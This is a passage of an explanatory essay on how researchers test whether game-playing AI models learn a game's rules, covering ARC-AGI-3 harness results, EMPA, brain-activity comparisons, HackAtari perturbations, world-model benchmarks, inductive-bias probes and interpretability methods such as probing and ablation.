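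When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* covers 160 runs by two later models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. These models usually identified what an action did but failed to turn this into a usable rule. In one game, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth step that one action rotated a container and by its sixth that another poured paint. It never inferred that it had to rotate the container and then pour to copy a target pattern.

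The models also misidentified new games as Breakout, Tetris or Frogger and wasted actions on mechanics that weren't there. In another game, Opus completed the first level in 37 actions with a strategy based on the false rule that a click teleported its character. That level was easy enough to complete with the wrong rule, but the next one required pushing and matching shapes, and Opus never recovered. Completing one level is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the rules.

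The foundation argues that reading the grid did not hold these models back. Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game when it played through a harness from Duke University. But the harness let the model run Python code over its history of frames, so the code may have helped it find objects. The improvement shows that the numbers in the grid contain enough information to win, but not that the model could group cells into objects on its own.

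*Witness* (2026), a benchmark of hidden-rule puzzles that also presents its boards as text, separates discovering rules from using them. Telling Claude Opus 5 the true rules raised its score on the first five levels of the validation games from 59.9 to 97.8. A 27-billion-parameter open model gained only 2.1 points from the same help and still struggled. A small model's low score may therefore be weak evidence of how well it can infer rules.

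### Where a model keeps the rules between turns

OpenAI was surprised that GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the official test and looked at what the harness passed to the model. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning but kept its past moves and some brief notes. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. Even at one character per cell, 43 frames would exceed that limit.

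OpenAI then turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation, and compaction summarises old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI doesn't give a separate score for each setting, and it has an interest in making its model look good. But according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepts general settings that are available to every customer. He objects to harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark.

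In September 2026, ARC Prize found a larger effect with GPT-6 Astra on the 55 semi-private games, which it uses to test commercial models. Its Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. Its Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form that outsiders can't read, and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores:

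| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Astra must have had a good idea of what its actions would do, because a program that tried actions blindly until something worked could not have used so few.

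Astra's notes show some of what it had worked out. It invented a shorthand for each game to record objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans. In a game with extending arms, "retract10 to2" was one step in a plan to change the length of the colour 10 arm. Another note matched operations to the cells that triggered them, such as "rotate=(49,18)". In a game about carrying things, a note gave the turn, the player's position, the direction it faced and the fact that its hands were empty. The notes contain the information an object representation needs, but they are text the model wrote and don't show how its activations represent the same objects.

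Both harnesses used the same weights, so the gain of almost 36 points at maximum effort came from what the harness kept between turns. Much of what Astra learned about a particular game must therefore have been in its retained reasoning, summaries and record of play. The weights provided the general ability to infer rules and act on them. A researcher looking for a new game's rules inside such a network should examine its activations while this retained material is in the input.

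The gain may come mainly from the record of play and its compaction, rather than from retained reasoning. The Provider Adapter harness raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7% even with effort set to "none", when there should be little private reasoning to preserve. However, ARC Prize did not test the features separately.

Some systems keep the rules outside the network. In *Twin* (2026), a coding agent writes each game's rules as a Python program and revises the program until it correctly predicts every transition seen so far. The system scored 93.3% on ARC-AGI-3. In its tests, the hidden goal was harder to infer than the mechanics. A program can reproduce every observed move without specifying which final position wins.

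Practice on similar games may explain part of the recent gains. Opus 5, which scored 30.2%, was the first leading model whose developer could have prepared it for the published format, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out. In earlier tests on Witness, it improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. On one puzzle with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move, so it can't have inferred them from play. On a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Astra came out after Opus 5, so the same doubt applies to its score.

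### A language for rules and an agent that searches it

The Video Game Description Language (VGDL), which Tom Schaul designed in 2013, can specify exactly what a player has to discover. A VGDL game has three parts. Object descriptions define how each kind of object moves. For example, a missile with speed 2 that faces right goes from (x, y) to (x + 2, y). Interaction rules define what happens when two kinds of object touch, such as "the door blocks the player unless the player holds a key", and this contact causes every change except each object's own movement. Termination rules define when the game ends, for example when no blue objects remain.

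Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, built an agent that searches for these rules directly. They call it EMPA, the Exploring, Modeling, and Planning Agent. It receives a list of objects, locations and contacts, not an image. A candidate set of rules θ is a theory of the game, and EMPA scores each theory by how well it explains S, the sequence of states that it has seen, given A, the actions that it took:

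$$P(\theta \mid S, A) \propto P(\theta) \times P(S \mid A, \theta)$$

The first factor on the right is the theory's probability before play. EMPA sets this equal for all theories, so only the fit to the observations matters. For example, suppose a block moves one cell to the right three times in a row. If it is a missile of speed 1 that faces right, those moves have probability 1. If it wanders at random, choosing equally each time among four directions and staying put, they have probability (1/5)³, or 1 in 125. The three observations therefore favour the missile theory by 125 to 1. This is how EMPA can learn so quickly even though ten kinds of object allow more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible games.

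EMPA also explores to learn the rules, planning routes to objects whose effects it hasn't yet observed, touching them and updating its theory. To win, it searches through futures simulated with its most probable theory, with extra reward for reaching subgoals.

Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games in which every object was a plain coloured block. They measured learning efficiency as the share of levels completed multiplied by the number of levels completed per step. EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 games. Double DQN (DDQN), a refinement of DQN, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games. When the researchers replaced EMPA's planned exploration with mostly random exploration, it failed on many games that require a long sequence of steps before any reward.

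But EMPA had a big advantage, because it searched for rules in the same language the developers had used to write the games. It considered only 14 kinds of interaction, and it assumed that a game ends when some kind of object runs out. Tsividis and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether the approach would work where the real rules fit that language less closely.

### Eight reasoning models and 32 people

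Language models don't have this built-in rulebook. In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models that write out their reasoning before answering: five Qwen3.5 models with 9 to 397 billion parameters, and DeepSeek V3.2, V4-Flash and V4-Pro. They compared the models with 32 adults who had learned VGDL games in a brain scanner. Each person played six games of nine levels, with 60 seconds per level. Later levels added new objects and rules.

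The models received each object's colour and grid position as text, along with the score, the inventory and the outcome of the last attempt. The researchers replaced revealing names such as "key" with colours and wrote three versions of the prompt. The minimal version gave only the available actions and the reply format. The elaborate version added a general description of grid games and hints about discovering rules, and the oracle version gave the true rules. The main results use the elaborate version, so the models had some help knowing what to look for.

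In one run with the minimal prompt, DeepSeek V3.2 worked out how to win Zelda without those hints. In this game, the player must fetch a key and take it to a door. The model first pressed "up", saw the dark blue object move from (6, 9) to (6, 8), and concluded that it controlled that object. After its first win at step 33, it inferred that it had to collect the orange object and carry it to the green one. It had also guessed that gold might be treasure, but revised this after it touched a gold object and died.

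Discovery time is the number of steps to the first win on a level. The table gives each player's median discovery time per game, averaged across games, and the share of levels solved.

| Player | Levels solved | Steps to first win |
|---|---|---|
| People | 75% | 73 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 65% | 71 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 59% | 121 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 55% | 78 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 11% | 61 |
| EMPA | 64% | 312 |
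| DDQN | 28% | 4,657 |

Discovery times include only levels that the player won, which can make them misleading. Qwen3.5-9B looks faster than people, but it solved only 11% of the levels, probably the easy ones. The similarity to people is more meaningful for the stronger models. Botos and colleagues also compared the distributions of discovery times, using a distance that is 0 when two distributions are identical. DeepSeek V4-Pro was closest to people at 0.28, compared with 0.49 for EMPA and 3.07 for DDQN.

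The solve rates for models and people are also hard to compare. Models had to win a level twice in a row before moving on, while people moved on after 60 seconds whether they had won or not. The human figure appears to include every level, so it counts people's wins on later levels that a stuck model never got to try. An appendix gives much higher rates for the models, including 87% for DeepSeek V3.2 and 50% for Qwen3.5-9B, probably because it leaves out levels they never reached. On the other hand, the models had no time limit for thinking between steps.

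The models did worse than people once they had won a level. People needed a median of 32 steps for each further win and EMPA needed 34, but the language models needed between 45 and 88. Some models replayed their first winning route, including its detours. In a key-and-door level, for example, a model would visit the door, then the key, then the door again, even when it had mentioned the shorter route in its reasoning. Smaller models also repeated old moves after other characters had moved elsewhere. This looks more like copying a successful sequence than planning from a learned rule. Larger Qwen models did less of this copying, and the DeepSeek models did almost none.

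The stronger models did much better with written reasoning. When Botos and colleagues turned it off and left only past observations and actions in the conversation, DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 65% to 18% and Qwen3.5-397B from 55% to 19%. Together with the ARC-AGI-3 harness results, this suggests that these models depend heavily on their own written text. But the change removed both the reasoning before each move and the record of earlier reasoning, so it's unclear which mattered more.

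EMPA, which uses a prepared rule language instead of general training, solved about as many levels as the best language model. Its results varied widely between games. In the appendix to *Reason to Play*, it wins 100% of the levels in Plaque Attack but only 6% in a longer version of Bait, a game about pushing boxes into holes. In 2021 it had learned the shorter version as fast as the median person. An overall solve rate is therefore a poor guide to whether explicit search or a language model is better at discovering rules.

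### Predicting brain activity from a model's activations

Botos and colleagues used the scanner recordings to test whether the models' activations resembled brain activity during the same games. The recordings came from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. The main analysis covers 21 of the 32 people. The researchers gave each model the game states that a person had seen, as text, and recorded the activations at the last position of the input, without having the model reason or choose a move.

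They then fitted a regression for each small volume of the brain, called a voxel. Blood flow lags behind neural activity, so the regression predicts the signal at scan t from activations two to five scans earlier:

$$\hat{y}_v(t) = \sum_{d=2}^{5} w_{v,d} \cdot x(t-d) + n_v(t)$$

Here x is a compressed version of the model's activations, and the weights w are specific to voxel v. The term n accounts for key presses, the game and level being played, and the passage of time. Without n, a model could appear to match the brain only because both responded to a change of level. The researchers fitted the weights on two thirds of the levels and predicted the signal on the rest. They then correlated the part of the prediction that came from the activations with the real signal.

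In visual areas, the strongest language models reached correlations of about 0.07 to 0.10, while DDQN and the other game-trained networks stayed below 0.015. A correlation of 0.10 accounts for 1% of the variation in the signal. Scanner noise limits how high any correlation can go, but the researchers couldn't estimate that limit because no two people played the same way for long.

A network with random weights can sometimes predict brain activity surprisingly well, because it still turns each input into a rich set of numbers. Botos and colleagues therefore tested three Qwen models with their weights randomised. The trained versions' predictions correlated with brain activity 6.4 to 6.9 times more strongly. Training therefore improves the match, but the improvement need not come from anything the model learned about these games, since its weights were fixed before it saw them.

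Further tests tied the match to the current state of the game. Shuffling the order of the activations reduced the correlation substantially, so the match depended on what was happening at each moment. Halving the history barely changed the correlation, and keeping only a tenth of the history lowered it modestly. Giving the model the true rules also made little difference, which suggests that the match didn't depend on knowing the rules or planning with them.

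A person and a model can both represent where the objects are without learning the rules in the same way. The correlation also doesn't show that the model uses the matching activations to choose its moves. Testing that would require an experiment that changes those activations. A model's size and skill were poor guides to how well it predicted brain activity. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B predicted it best, while DeepSeek V3.2, which solved the most levels, was among the weaker predictors. EMPA predicted it poorly, but the researchers used only a vector summary of EMPA's theory and left out its planning and exploration.

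The models received the games only as text, so the match with visual areas is not evidence that they can see the games. Botos and colleagues describe the models as trained purely on text and find the match puzzling for that reason. But at least one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, can process video, as its use as the judge in PlaySuite shows. Its training on images may therefore have contributed to the match, even though it received none during the experiment.

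## Does good play or prediction show that a model has learned the game's laws?

GPT-6 Astra wrote down the rules it had inferred, but most game-playing networks write nothing, so researchers have to use a network's behaviour to judge what it learned. One way is to change only one thing in a game and check whether the network's behaviour changes as the game's laws require.

In the bat-and-ball game described earlier, a ball at (116, 8) moves 8 pixels right and 6 up per frame, bounces off the top wall and crosses the bat's line at height 10. The laws of the game determine what each change should do to that height:

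| Change | Height at which the ball crosses the bat's line |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| Ball drawn in another colour | 10 |
| Opponent's bat stands still after its return | 10 |
| Ball's vertical speed doubled to 12 | 28 |
| Top wall moved down by 4 pixels | 18 |

Good evidence that a player has learned a law requires testing it with both changes that should not affect its behaviour and changes that should alter that behaviour by a known amount. A player that always waits at height 10 would pass the colour and opponent tests without knowing anything about balls or walls. Another player might have learned how a bounce works but still fail all four tests because it makes mistakes whenever the screen looks unfamiliar.

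The bat must also be slow. Otherwise, a player that only follows the ball could pass every test. Suppose the bat moves at most 5 pixels per frame and starts with its centre at height 8. With the vertical speed doubled, the ball passes through heights 4 and 16 before it arrives at 28. A player that follows the ball moves the bat up to height 4, then down to 9 and 14, so its 15-pixel bat misses. A player that calculates the crossing point moves down from the start, reaches 23 and returns the ball.

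### Easier games, lower scores

The opponent in Atari Pong is programmed to move its bat up or down towards the ball, so the bat's height is a good guide to the ball's height. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) explains that trained agents rely on this cue. When researchers hid the opponent or changed how it moved, the agents' scores fell, although the ball still obeyed the same laws. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect a network's output, had marked the ball and both bats, so anyone looking at them would have thought the agents were tracking the ball.

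Because the source code of the Atari games isn't public, Delfosse and colleagues change the games by overwriting the console's memory during play. In their Pong test, they read the ball's horizontal speed from memory to tell when it is heading for the agent. Whenever it is, they reset the opponent's vertical position to its previous value, so the opponent returns the ball and then stands still.

The HackAtari test set contains more than 220 changes to over 30 games. Most make the game easier for a person, so added difficulty can't explain a lower score on those. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, one change stops all the cars. A change to Kangaroo removes the monkeys and coconuts that can kill the player, and one to Space Invaders moves the protective shields one or three pixels to the right.

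Ten kinds of agent trained on 200 million frames of the original games. The researchers then tested them on 17 games with one to four changes each. On a scale where random play scores 0 and an expert human scores 1, DQN's score fell by 1.3 and PPO's by 1.2. IMPALA has a more complex network, and its score fell by 0.5 but stayed above the expert level. Agents that worked from extracted objects instead of raw pixels were largely unaffected by new colours but did worse when the gameplay changed. SCoBots, which chooses its moves with decision trees, was the most robust of these agents, and its score fell by 0.2.

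In a comparison on 15 games, about 130 people each practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played a changed version for 15. People's scores on the changed versions were higher in 13 games, slightly lower in Bank Heist and clearly lower in Ms. Pac-Man, which had a new maze. With the same changes, IMPALA's score fell by more than half in ten of the 15 games.

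That comparison probably overstates the gap. The researchers chose changes that they expected people to handle well and that most agents handled badly. People could also learn during their 15 minutes with the changed game, while the agents' weights stayed fixed.

Still, an agent should be able to cross a road full of stationary cars if it has learned that only contact with a car sends the chicken back. The low scores are good evidence that these agents hadn't learned their games' laws in a reusable form, but weaker evidence of what they had learned instead. Pong is the clearest case, because the researchers had a specific cue in mind and changed only that.

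### A system with objects and causes built in

Vicarious had already built a system that handled changed layouts well. *Schema Networks* (2017) describes a program that learns explicit causes of events. Each schema is a small rule with a list of conditions, such as the positions of nearby objects or the player's action. For example, a schema might predict that a bat at one position will be one step further left in the next frame if the player presses "left". A schema φ applies only if all its conditions c hold, and any one schema is enough to produce the predicted outcome y:

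$$\hat{y} = \phi_1 \lor \phi_2 \lor \dots, \qquad \phi_k = c_{k,1} \land c_{k,2} \land \dots$$

This is close to the definition of a mechanic given earlier. The program adds schemas one at a time, accepting a schema only if it makes no false predictions on the data so far and explains something the existing ones don't. To choose a move, the program picks a reward that looks reachable and works backwards through the schemas to find actions that would cause it.

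Vicarious trained the system on 100,000 frames of a small version of Breakout and tested it on other layouts without further training. It compared the results with A3C, a network that learns by trial and error:

| Breakout version | A3C, image only | A3C, image and object information | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bat a few pixels higher | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Wall in the middle | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
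| Group of bricks that moves when hit | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Three balls and no bricks | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |

The Schema Network averaged 36.3 on standard Breakout, so moving the bat or adding a wall hardly affected its score. A3C may have done badly on the changed versions partly because it had barely learned the original. It trained on only 200,000 frames, a thousandth of what the HackAtari agents received, and the comparison includes no A3C score for standard Breakout.

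Another test was less favourable to the Schema Network than *Schema Networks* suggests. Hitting a brick gained a point if its colour was good and lost one if it was bad. Good and bad bricks were mixed at random in training, but in the test all the good ones were on one side. The Schema Network averaged 6.3 and the image-only A3C averaged 6.0, which is no real difference. Only the A3C version with object information, which averaged −1.8, fits the paper's conclusion that A3C had no preference for the good side.

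The Schema Network also received a perfect list of objects, with a separate entry for every pixel of each object, so it never had to find them in pixels. EMPA later received its objects ready-made too. When Vicarious added moving obstacles, which changed how things moved as well as where they were, the Schema Network needed more training. Its results are therefore good evidence that objects and explicit causes make a player robust to new layouts, but they don't show whether an ordinary network can discover those objects and causes from the screen.

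### Good pictures that break the rules

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model that predicts the next frames of a video needs to learn the laws of motion. They trained video generators on simulations of plain two-dimensional shapes, whose motion followed laws such as inertia and the conservation of energy, according to the project's web page. The simulator could produce unlimited data, so they could also check whether more data and larger models helped.

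The models predicted perfectly when new scenes came from the same range as the training scenes. When a scene combined familiar elements in a new way, their predictions improved with scale. They failed outside the training range, and Kang and colleagues concluded that scaling alone was not enough for the models to discover the laws. The models seemed to copy the closest training example instead. Which example counted as closest depended most on colour, then size, velocity and shape.

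That order is nearly the reverse of what most games require, since a ball's colour seldom affects its path. A model that copied in this way and had seen only slow red balls and fast blue ones might well slow down a fast red ball.

Text prompts make later video generators harder to test. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that a model may make an apple fall either because it has learned how things fall or because the prompt mentioned falling. Game world models avoid some of this ambiguity because they generate gameplay in response to the player's key presses, and the game's rules determine what should follow.

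Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *StatePlay*, measured how often such models keep the rules of the fighting game Street Fighter 3. A character can use a special attack called a super art only when its skill meter is full, and a round ends when either fighter's health reaches zero. The researchers' own system, StatePlay, adds a small network that predicts the timer, health and skill meters alongside the network that generates the frames, and the two exchange information. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 judged 100 generated clips from each model:

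| Model | Similarity to real frames (1 = identical) | Attacks that matched the command | Rules kept, Gemini's judgement | Rules kept, GPT's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five existing models, no extra training | 0.14–0.34 | not measured | 41–48% | 42–53% |
| ReactiveGWM, trained on the same clips as StatePlay | 0.376 | 100% | 63.7% | 59.7% |
| StatePlay | 0.378 | 95% | 82.3% | 78.3% |

Realistic frames and responsive controls are poor evidence that a model has learned a game's mechanics. ReactiveGWM's frames were almost as close to the real game as StatePlay's, and it carried out every attack correctly, but it broke the rules in nearly four out of ten clips. In one clip, a fighter with no health left kept standing and attacking.

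The scores of the five existing models may be even less impressive than they look. The test clips cover wins, losses, successful super arts, super arts that fail because the meter isn't full, and ordinary fighting. If these categories are equally common, a model that never showed a knockout or a super art would still score 40%, because it would be right about the failed super arts and the ordinary fighting.

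Accurate predictions of the game's numbers also didn't ensure that the generated video followed its rules. Lin and colleagues built a version that processed frames and game state in a single shared network. Its predictions of health, meters and time were almost as accurate as StatePlay's (0.943 compared with 0.947, where 1 is perfect), but Gemini judged that it followed the rules in only 64.7% of clips. The correct health value was available to the network, but the fight it generated often didn't match that value. Similarly, Claude failed to use the ball's position in Pong until it had written the position down.

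StatePlay's own score is evidence only about familiar rules. The system trained on 10,000 clips of this one game, and the researchers made sure 40% showed wins, losses or attempted super arts. They didn't test whether it would follow a changed rule, such as a super art that needs only half a meter.

### Does acting teach physics better than watching?

Video models only watch, and many psychologists believe that children learn physics partly by handling things. In *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) tested whether acting also helps a vision-language model learn physics. They showed pictures of towers of two to four blocks to the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL. In one task the model judged whether a tower was stable, and in others it chose how far to move a misplaced block. Some copies learned by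 trial and error, with a reward that depended on the resulting tower, while others learned from examples of correct answers.

Models trained by either method did very well on the task they had practised. Those trained by trial and error judged stability correctly 94% of the time, and those trained on examples did so 97% of the time. Both groups scored almost the maximum of 20 when centring a block on top of a tower.

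Little of this carried over to related tasks. The sideways offset of the top block determines both whether the tower is stable and how far the block should move, so both tasks require the same information. After learning from examples to move the block, the model judged stability correctly only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For the model trained by trial and error, the paper reports 62% in its text and 79% in its results table. When the misplaced block lay on the floor beside the tower instead of on top of it, models trained on the top block scored about zero out of 20. On photographs of real wooden towers, the best model was right 60% of the time, below the human average.

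Some of the failures had little to do with physics. After learning by trial and error to give a sideways and an upward distance, the model scored 5.4 out of 20 when asked for the sideways distance alone, mainly because it kept giving two numbers. Its valid answers averaged 12.8.

After an older model, Qwen2.5-VL, had learned to move the top block, it learned to judge stability in fewer steps than a copy without that training. Testing only its first answers about stability would have missed this transfer. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues could also read a tower's stability and the block's offset from the activations of Qwen3-VL before any of this training. They suspect that a few pixels along the centre of the image were enough to show whether a tower was stable, so being able to read stability from the activations doesn't show that the model understood balance.

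The study is weak evidence against learning physics through play, because the interaction was very limited. The model made one move, received a number and never saw the tower fall. Another version showed the model the results of two earlier moves before it made a third. The model learned that task but couldn't transfer its skill even to the single-picture version. No model in the study played for hundreds of steps, as a newcomer to a video game does.

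### Testing what a model finds easy to learn

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, turned the idea of testing a model on a second task into a general procedure. They call it an inductive-bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is the kind of pattern it tends to assume when the data would allow several. If a network has learned the state of a game, then anything new it learns about the game should tend to depend on that state. Unlike the probes described earlier, this one doesn't read activations. It works as follows:

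1. Choose the world model to test for, and write down which state φ(x) it assigns to each input x. In the bat-and-ball game, x could be a sequence of frames and φ(x) the ball's current position and velocity.
2. Make a small dataset with invented labels that depend only on the state, for example by tossing a coin to give each state a 0 or a 1.
3. Train a copy of the network briefly on that dataset, and record its labels for other inputs.
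4. Repeat with many datasets (Vafa and colleagues used 100, each with 100 examples), and compare how the copies label pairs of inputs.

The labels are arbitrary, so the procedure doesn't score them as right or wrong. It checks whether two inputs in the same state get the same label, and whether inputs in different states can get different ones. If m̂ is the retrained network, the two measures are:

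$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat{m}(x) = \hat{m}(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big)$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\big(\hat{m}(x) = \hat{m}(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big)$$

A network that gives every input the same label would score perfectly on R-IB and fail on D-IB, so a good result requires high scores on both. In the bat-and-ball game, two rallies that reach the same position and velocity by different routes should get the same label. For states made of continuous quantities, Vafa and colleagues use numerical labels and compare the network with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state.

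For their main test, they trained a network with 109 million parameters on the coordinates of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is exact. But when they applied the probe, the network's outputs were often similar for orbits in very different states and different for orbits in similar states.

They then trained the network to predict the force between a planet and its sun, which Newton's law gives as

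$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, turned the network's predictions into a law. Five samples of solar systems gave five different laws, all of them nonsense. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), with no role for distance at all. The oracle's predictions gave Newton's law every time.

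Part of this test was unfair to the network, though that can't explain the whole failure. In the simulation, a planet is so much lighter than its sun that its mass hardly affects its orbit. The network could therefore infer almost nothing about that mass from the coordinates, although the force depends on it. But Vafa and colleagues also simulated pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses can be inferred from the motion. The recovered law was still wrong, with a force proportional to m₁/eʳ.

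Vafa and colleagues trained five types of network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, and each network's top choice for the next move was legal about 90% of the time. For the transformer, R-IB was 0.70 with this training and 0.71 without it, while D-IB fell from 0.84 to 0.62. In the other four types, training raised R-IB but lowered D-IB. After training, the networks were more likely to treat different boards as the same, especially boards with the same legal moves. When the researchers trained one network to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places but still produced a board with the right legal moves, so it had learned as much of the board as it needed to predict the next move.

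### When is a shortcut a partial law?

People would also fail some of these tests. The Ms. Pac-Man players did worse in a new maze, perhaps because they had learned safe routes through the old one, though Delfosse and colleagues think tiredness may have contributed. Dubey's players slowed down when plain blocks replaced familiar pictures. Kepler could predict the planets' positions very accurately from geometric patterns without knowing the law of gravitation, but he had still learned some laws. Failing outside a familiar range therefore doesn't show that someone has learned no law at all.

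His ellipses are better described as a partial law, and a network could have one too. A cue stops working as soon as its link with the outcome breaks, even if everything else is familiar. In Pong with a motionless opponent, the ball still moves at speeds and angles that the agent has met many times, so failure there is strong evidence that the agent relied on a cue. An agent with a partial law should pass that test, but it might predict bounces correctly only for vertical speeds up to 6 and make growing errors as the speed approaches 12.

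The Othello result also suggests testing a model on situations that require the same move now but would require different moves if the game changed. Suppose one ball is at (132, 4) and falling by 6 per frame, and another is at (132, 16) and rising by 6. Both move right by 8 per frame and cross the bat's line at (140, 10), so a player can treat them as identical and never lose a point. If the bat's line moves to x = 148, the balls cross it at heights 16 and 4. A player that tracks position and velocity can return both, but one that has learned only "go to 10" will miss at least one unless its bat is tall enough to cover both heights.

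The 15-pixel bat in the running example is just tall enough to do that, so an experimenter would need to shorten it or move its line further back. Otherwise, a player with only the cue would score the same as one that had learned the law.

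## How can one find where a network holds what it knows?

Two networks can make the same moves for different reasons, but their activations should then differ. Researchers examine activations in five main ways, listed here from the most modest claim to the most ambitious. A probe tests whether information about the ball can be read from a layer's activations. Ablation tests whether the network needs those activations, and activation patching tests whether one fact in them, such as the ball's direction, changes its move. Steering tests whether an experimenter can set that fact by hand. Feature tracing tries to reconstruct every step from the picture to the key press and is the hardest to check.

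### Probes: is the information readable?

To find out whether a layer represents the ball's height, a researcher runs the network on a few thousand frames, saves the layer's activations $h_\ell$ and fits a simple formula to them:

$$\hat{y} = w \cdot h_\ell + b$$

Here ŷ is the estimated height, w contains one multiplier per activation, and b is a constant. The network doesn't change. If the estimates are accurate on new frames, the height can be read from that layer.

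The ball's height was already in the pixels, though. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from activations that preserve the whole input. The probe may therefore be computing the ball's position itself, not reading it from the network. A good score for position is little evidence that the network learned it unless the same probe does worse on the raw pixels or on an untrained copy of the network.

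Hewitt and Liang check probes with a control task. They trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, a language network. Then they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the probes again on these labels. A probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They define selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

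| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The probe's hidden layer added a tenth of a point on the real task and made the probe much better at memorising. The control also changed which ELMo layer looked best. The first layer had slightly higher accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). A graph of probe accuracy by depth can therefore point to the wrong layer.

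*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks hardly resemble the real task. The word "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but the control gives it the same label everywhere, so a probe can succeed purely by memorising. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe reached 74.48% on random labels, which would make it the least selective of those compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Random labels are easy to learn when the activations clearly identify each word, so a high score on them can reflect the activations rather than the probe.

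Better controls test for the particular shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would help it when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could have scored well from position alone. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the real labels among activations from the same position. All 50 of the main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The equivalent in a game is to shuffle labels among frames from the same turn.

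A failed probe can also mislead, because the researcher may have tested for the wrong variable. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes two studies of a network that had learned Othello from lists of moves. In the first, only nonlinear probes could recover the board, so the probes might have been computing it themselves. In the second, linear probes worked once the researchers labelled the pieces "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. A network that plays the bat-and-ball game might represent the ball's distance from the bat instead of its height on the screen.

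Even a well-controlled probe shows only that information is available, not that the network uses it. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) probed vision-language models just before they answered. The probes identified which items belonged to the correct solution more accurately than they predicted whether the model would answer correctly.

### Ablation: does the network need it?

Ablation means removing some activations and measuring how much worse the network does. The simplest method replaces them with zeros, but the network may never produce zeros there in normal use, so it can fail merely because the next layer receives unusual input. Replacing the activations with their average over many inputs is less disruptive. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) used averages on vision-language models that answer questions about diagrams. The researchers found the image patches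 where probes read the diagram well, then replaced the activations there at early, middle and late layers of both the vision encoder and the language model. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, note that researchers still don't agree on the best replacement.

Ablation is also unspecific. Wiping out a layer's activations removes its information about the ball, but it may also remove information about the bat, the score and the instruction to answer with one word. If the model then plays badly, the experimenter doesn't know which loss caused it.

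The opposite error, underestimating a component's role, happens when other parts of the network take over its job. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes attention heads that do little until someone disables the head that normally does the job. In one study, these backup heads compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so ablation revealed less than a third of the original head's contribution.

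### Patching: which fact changes the move?

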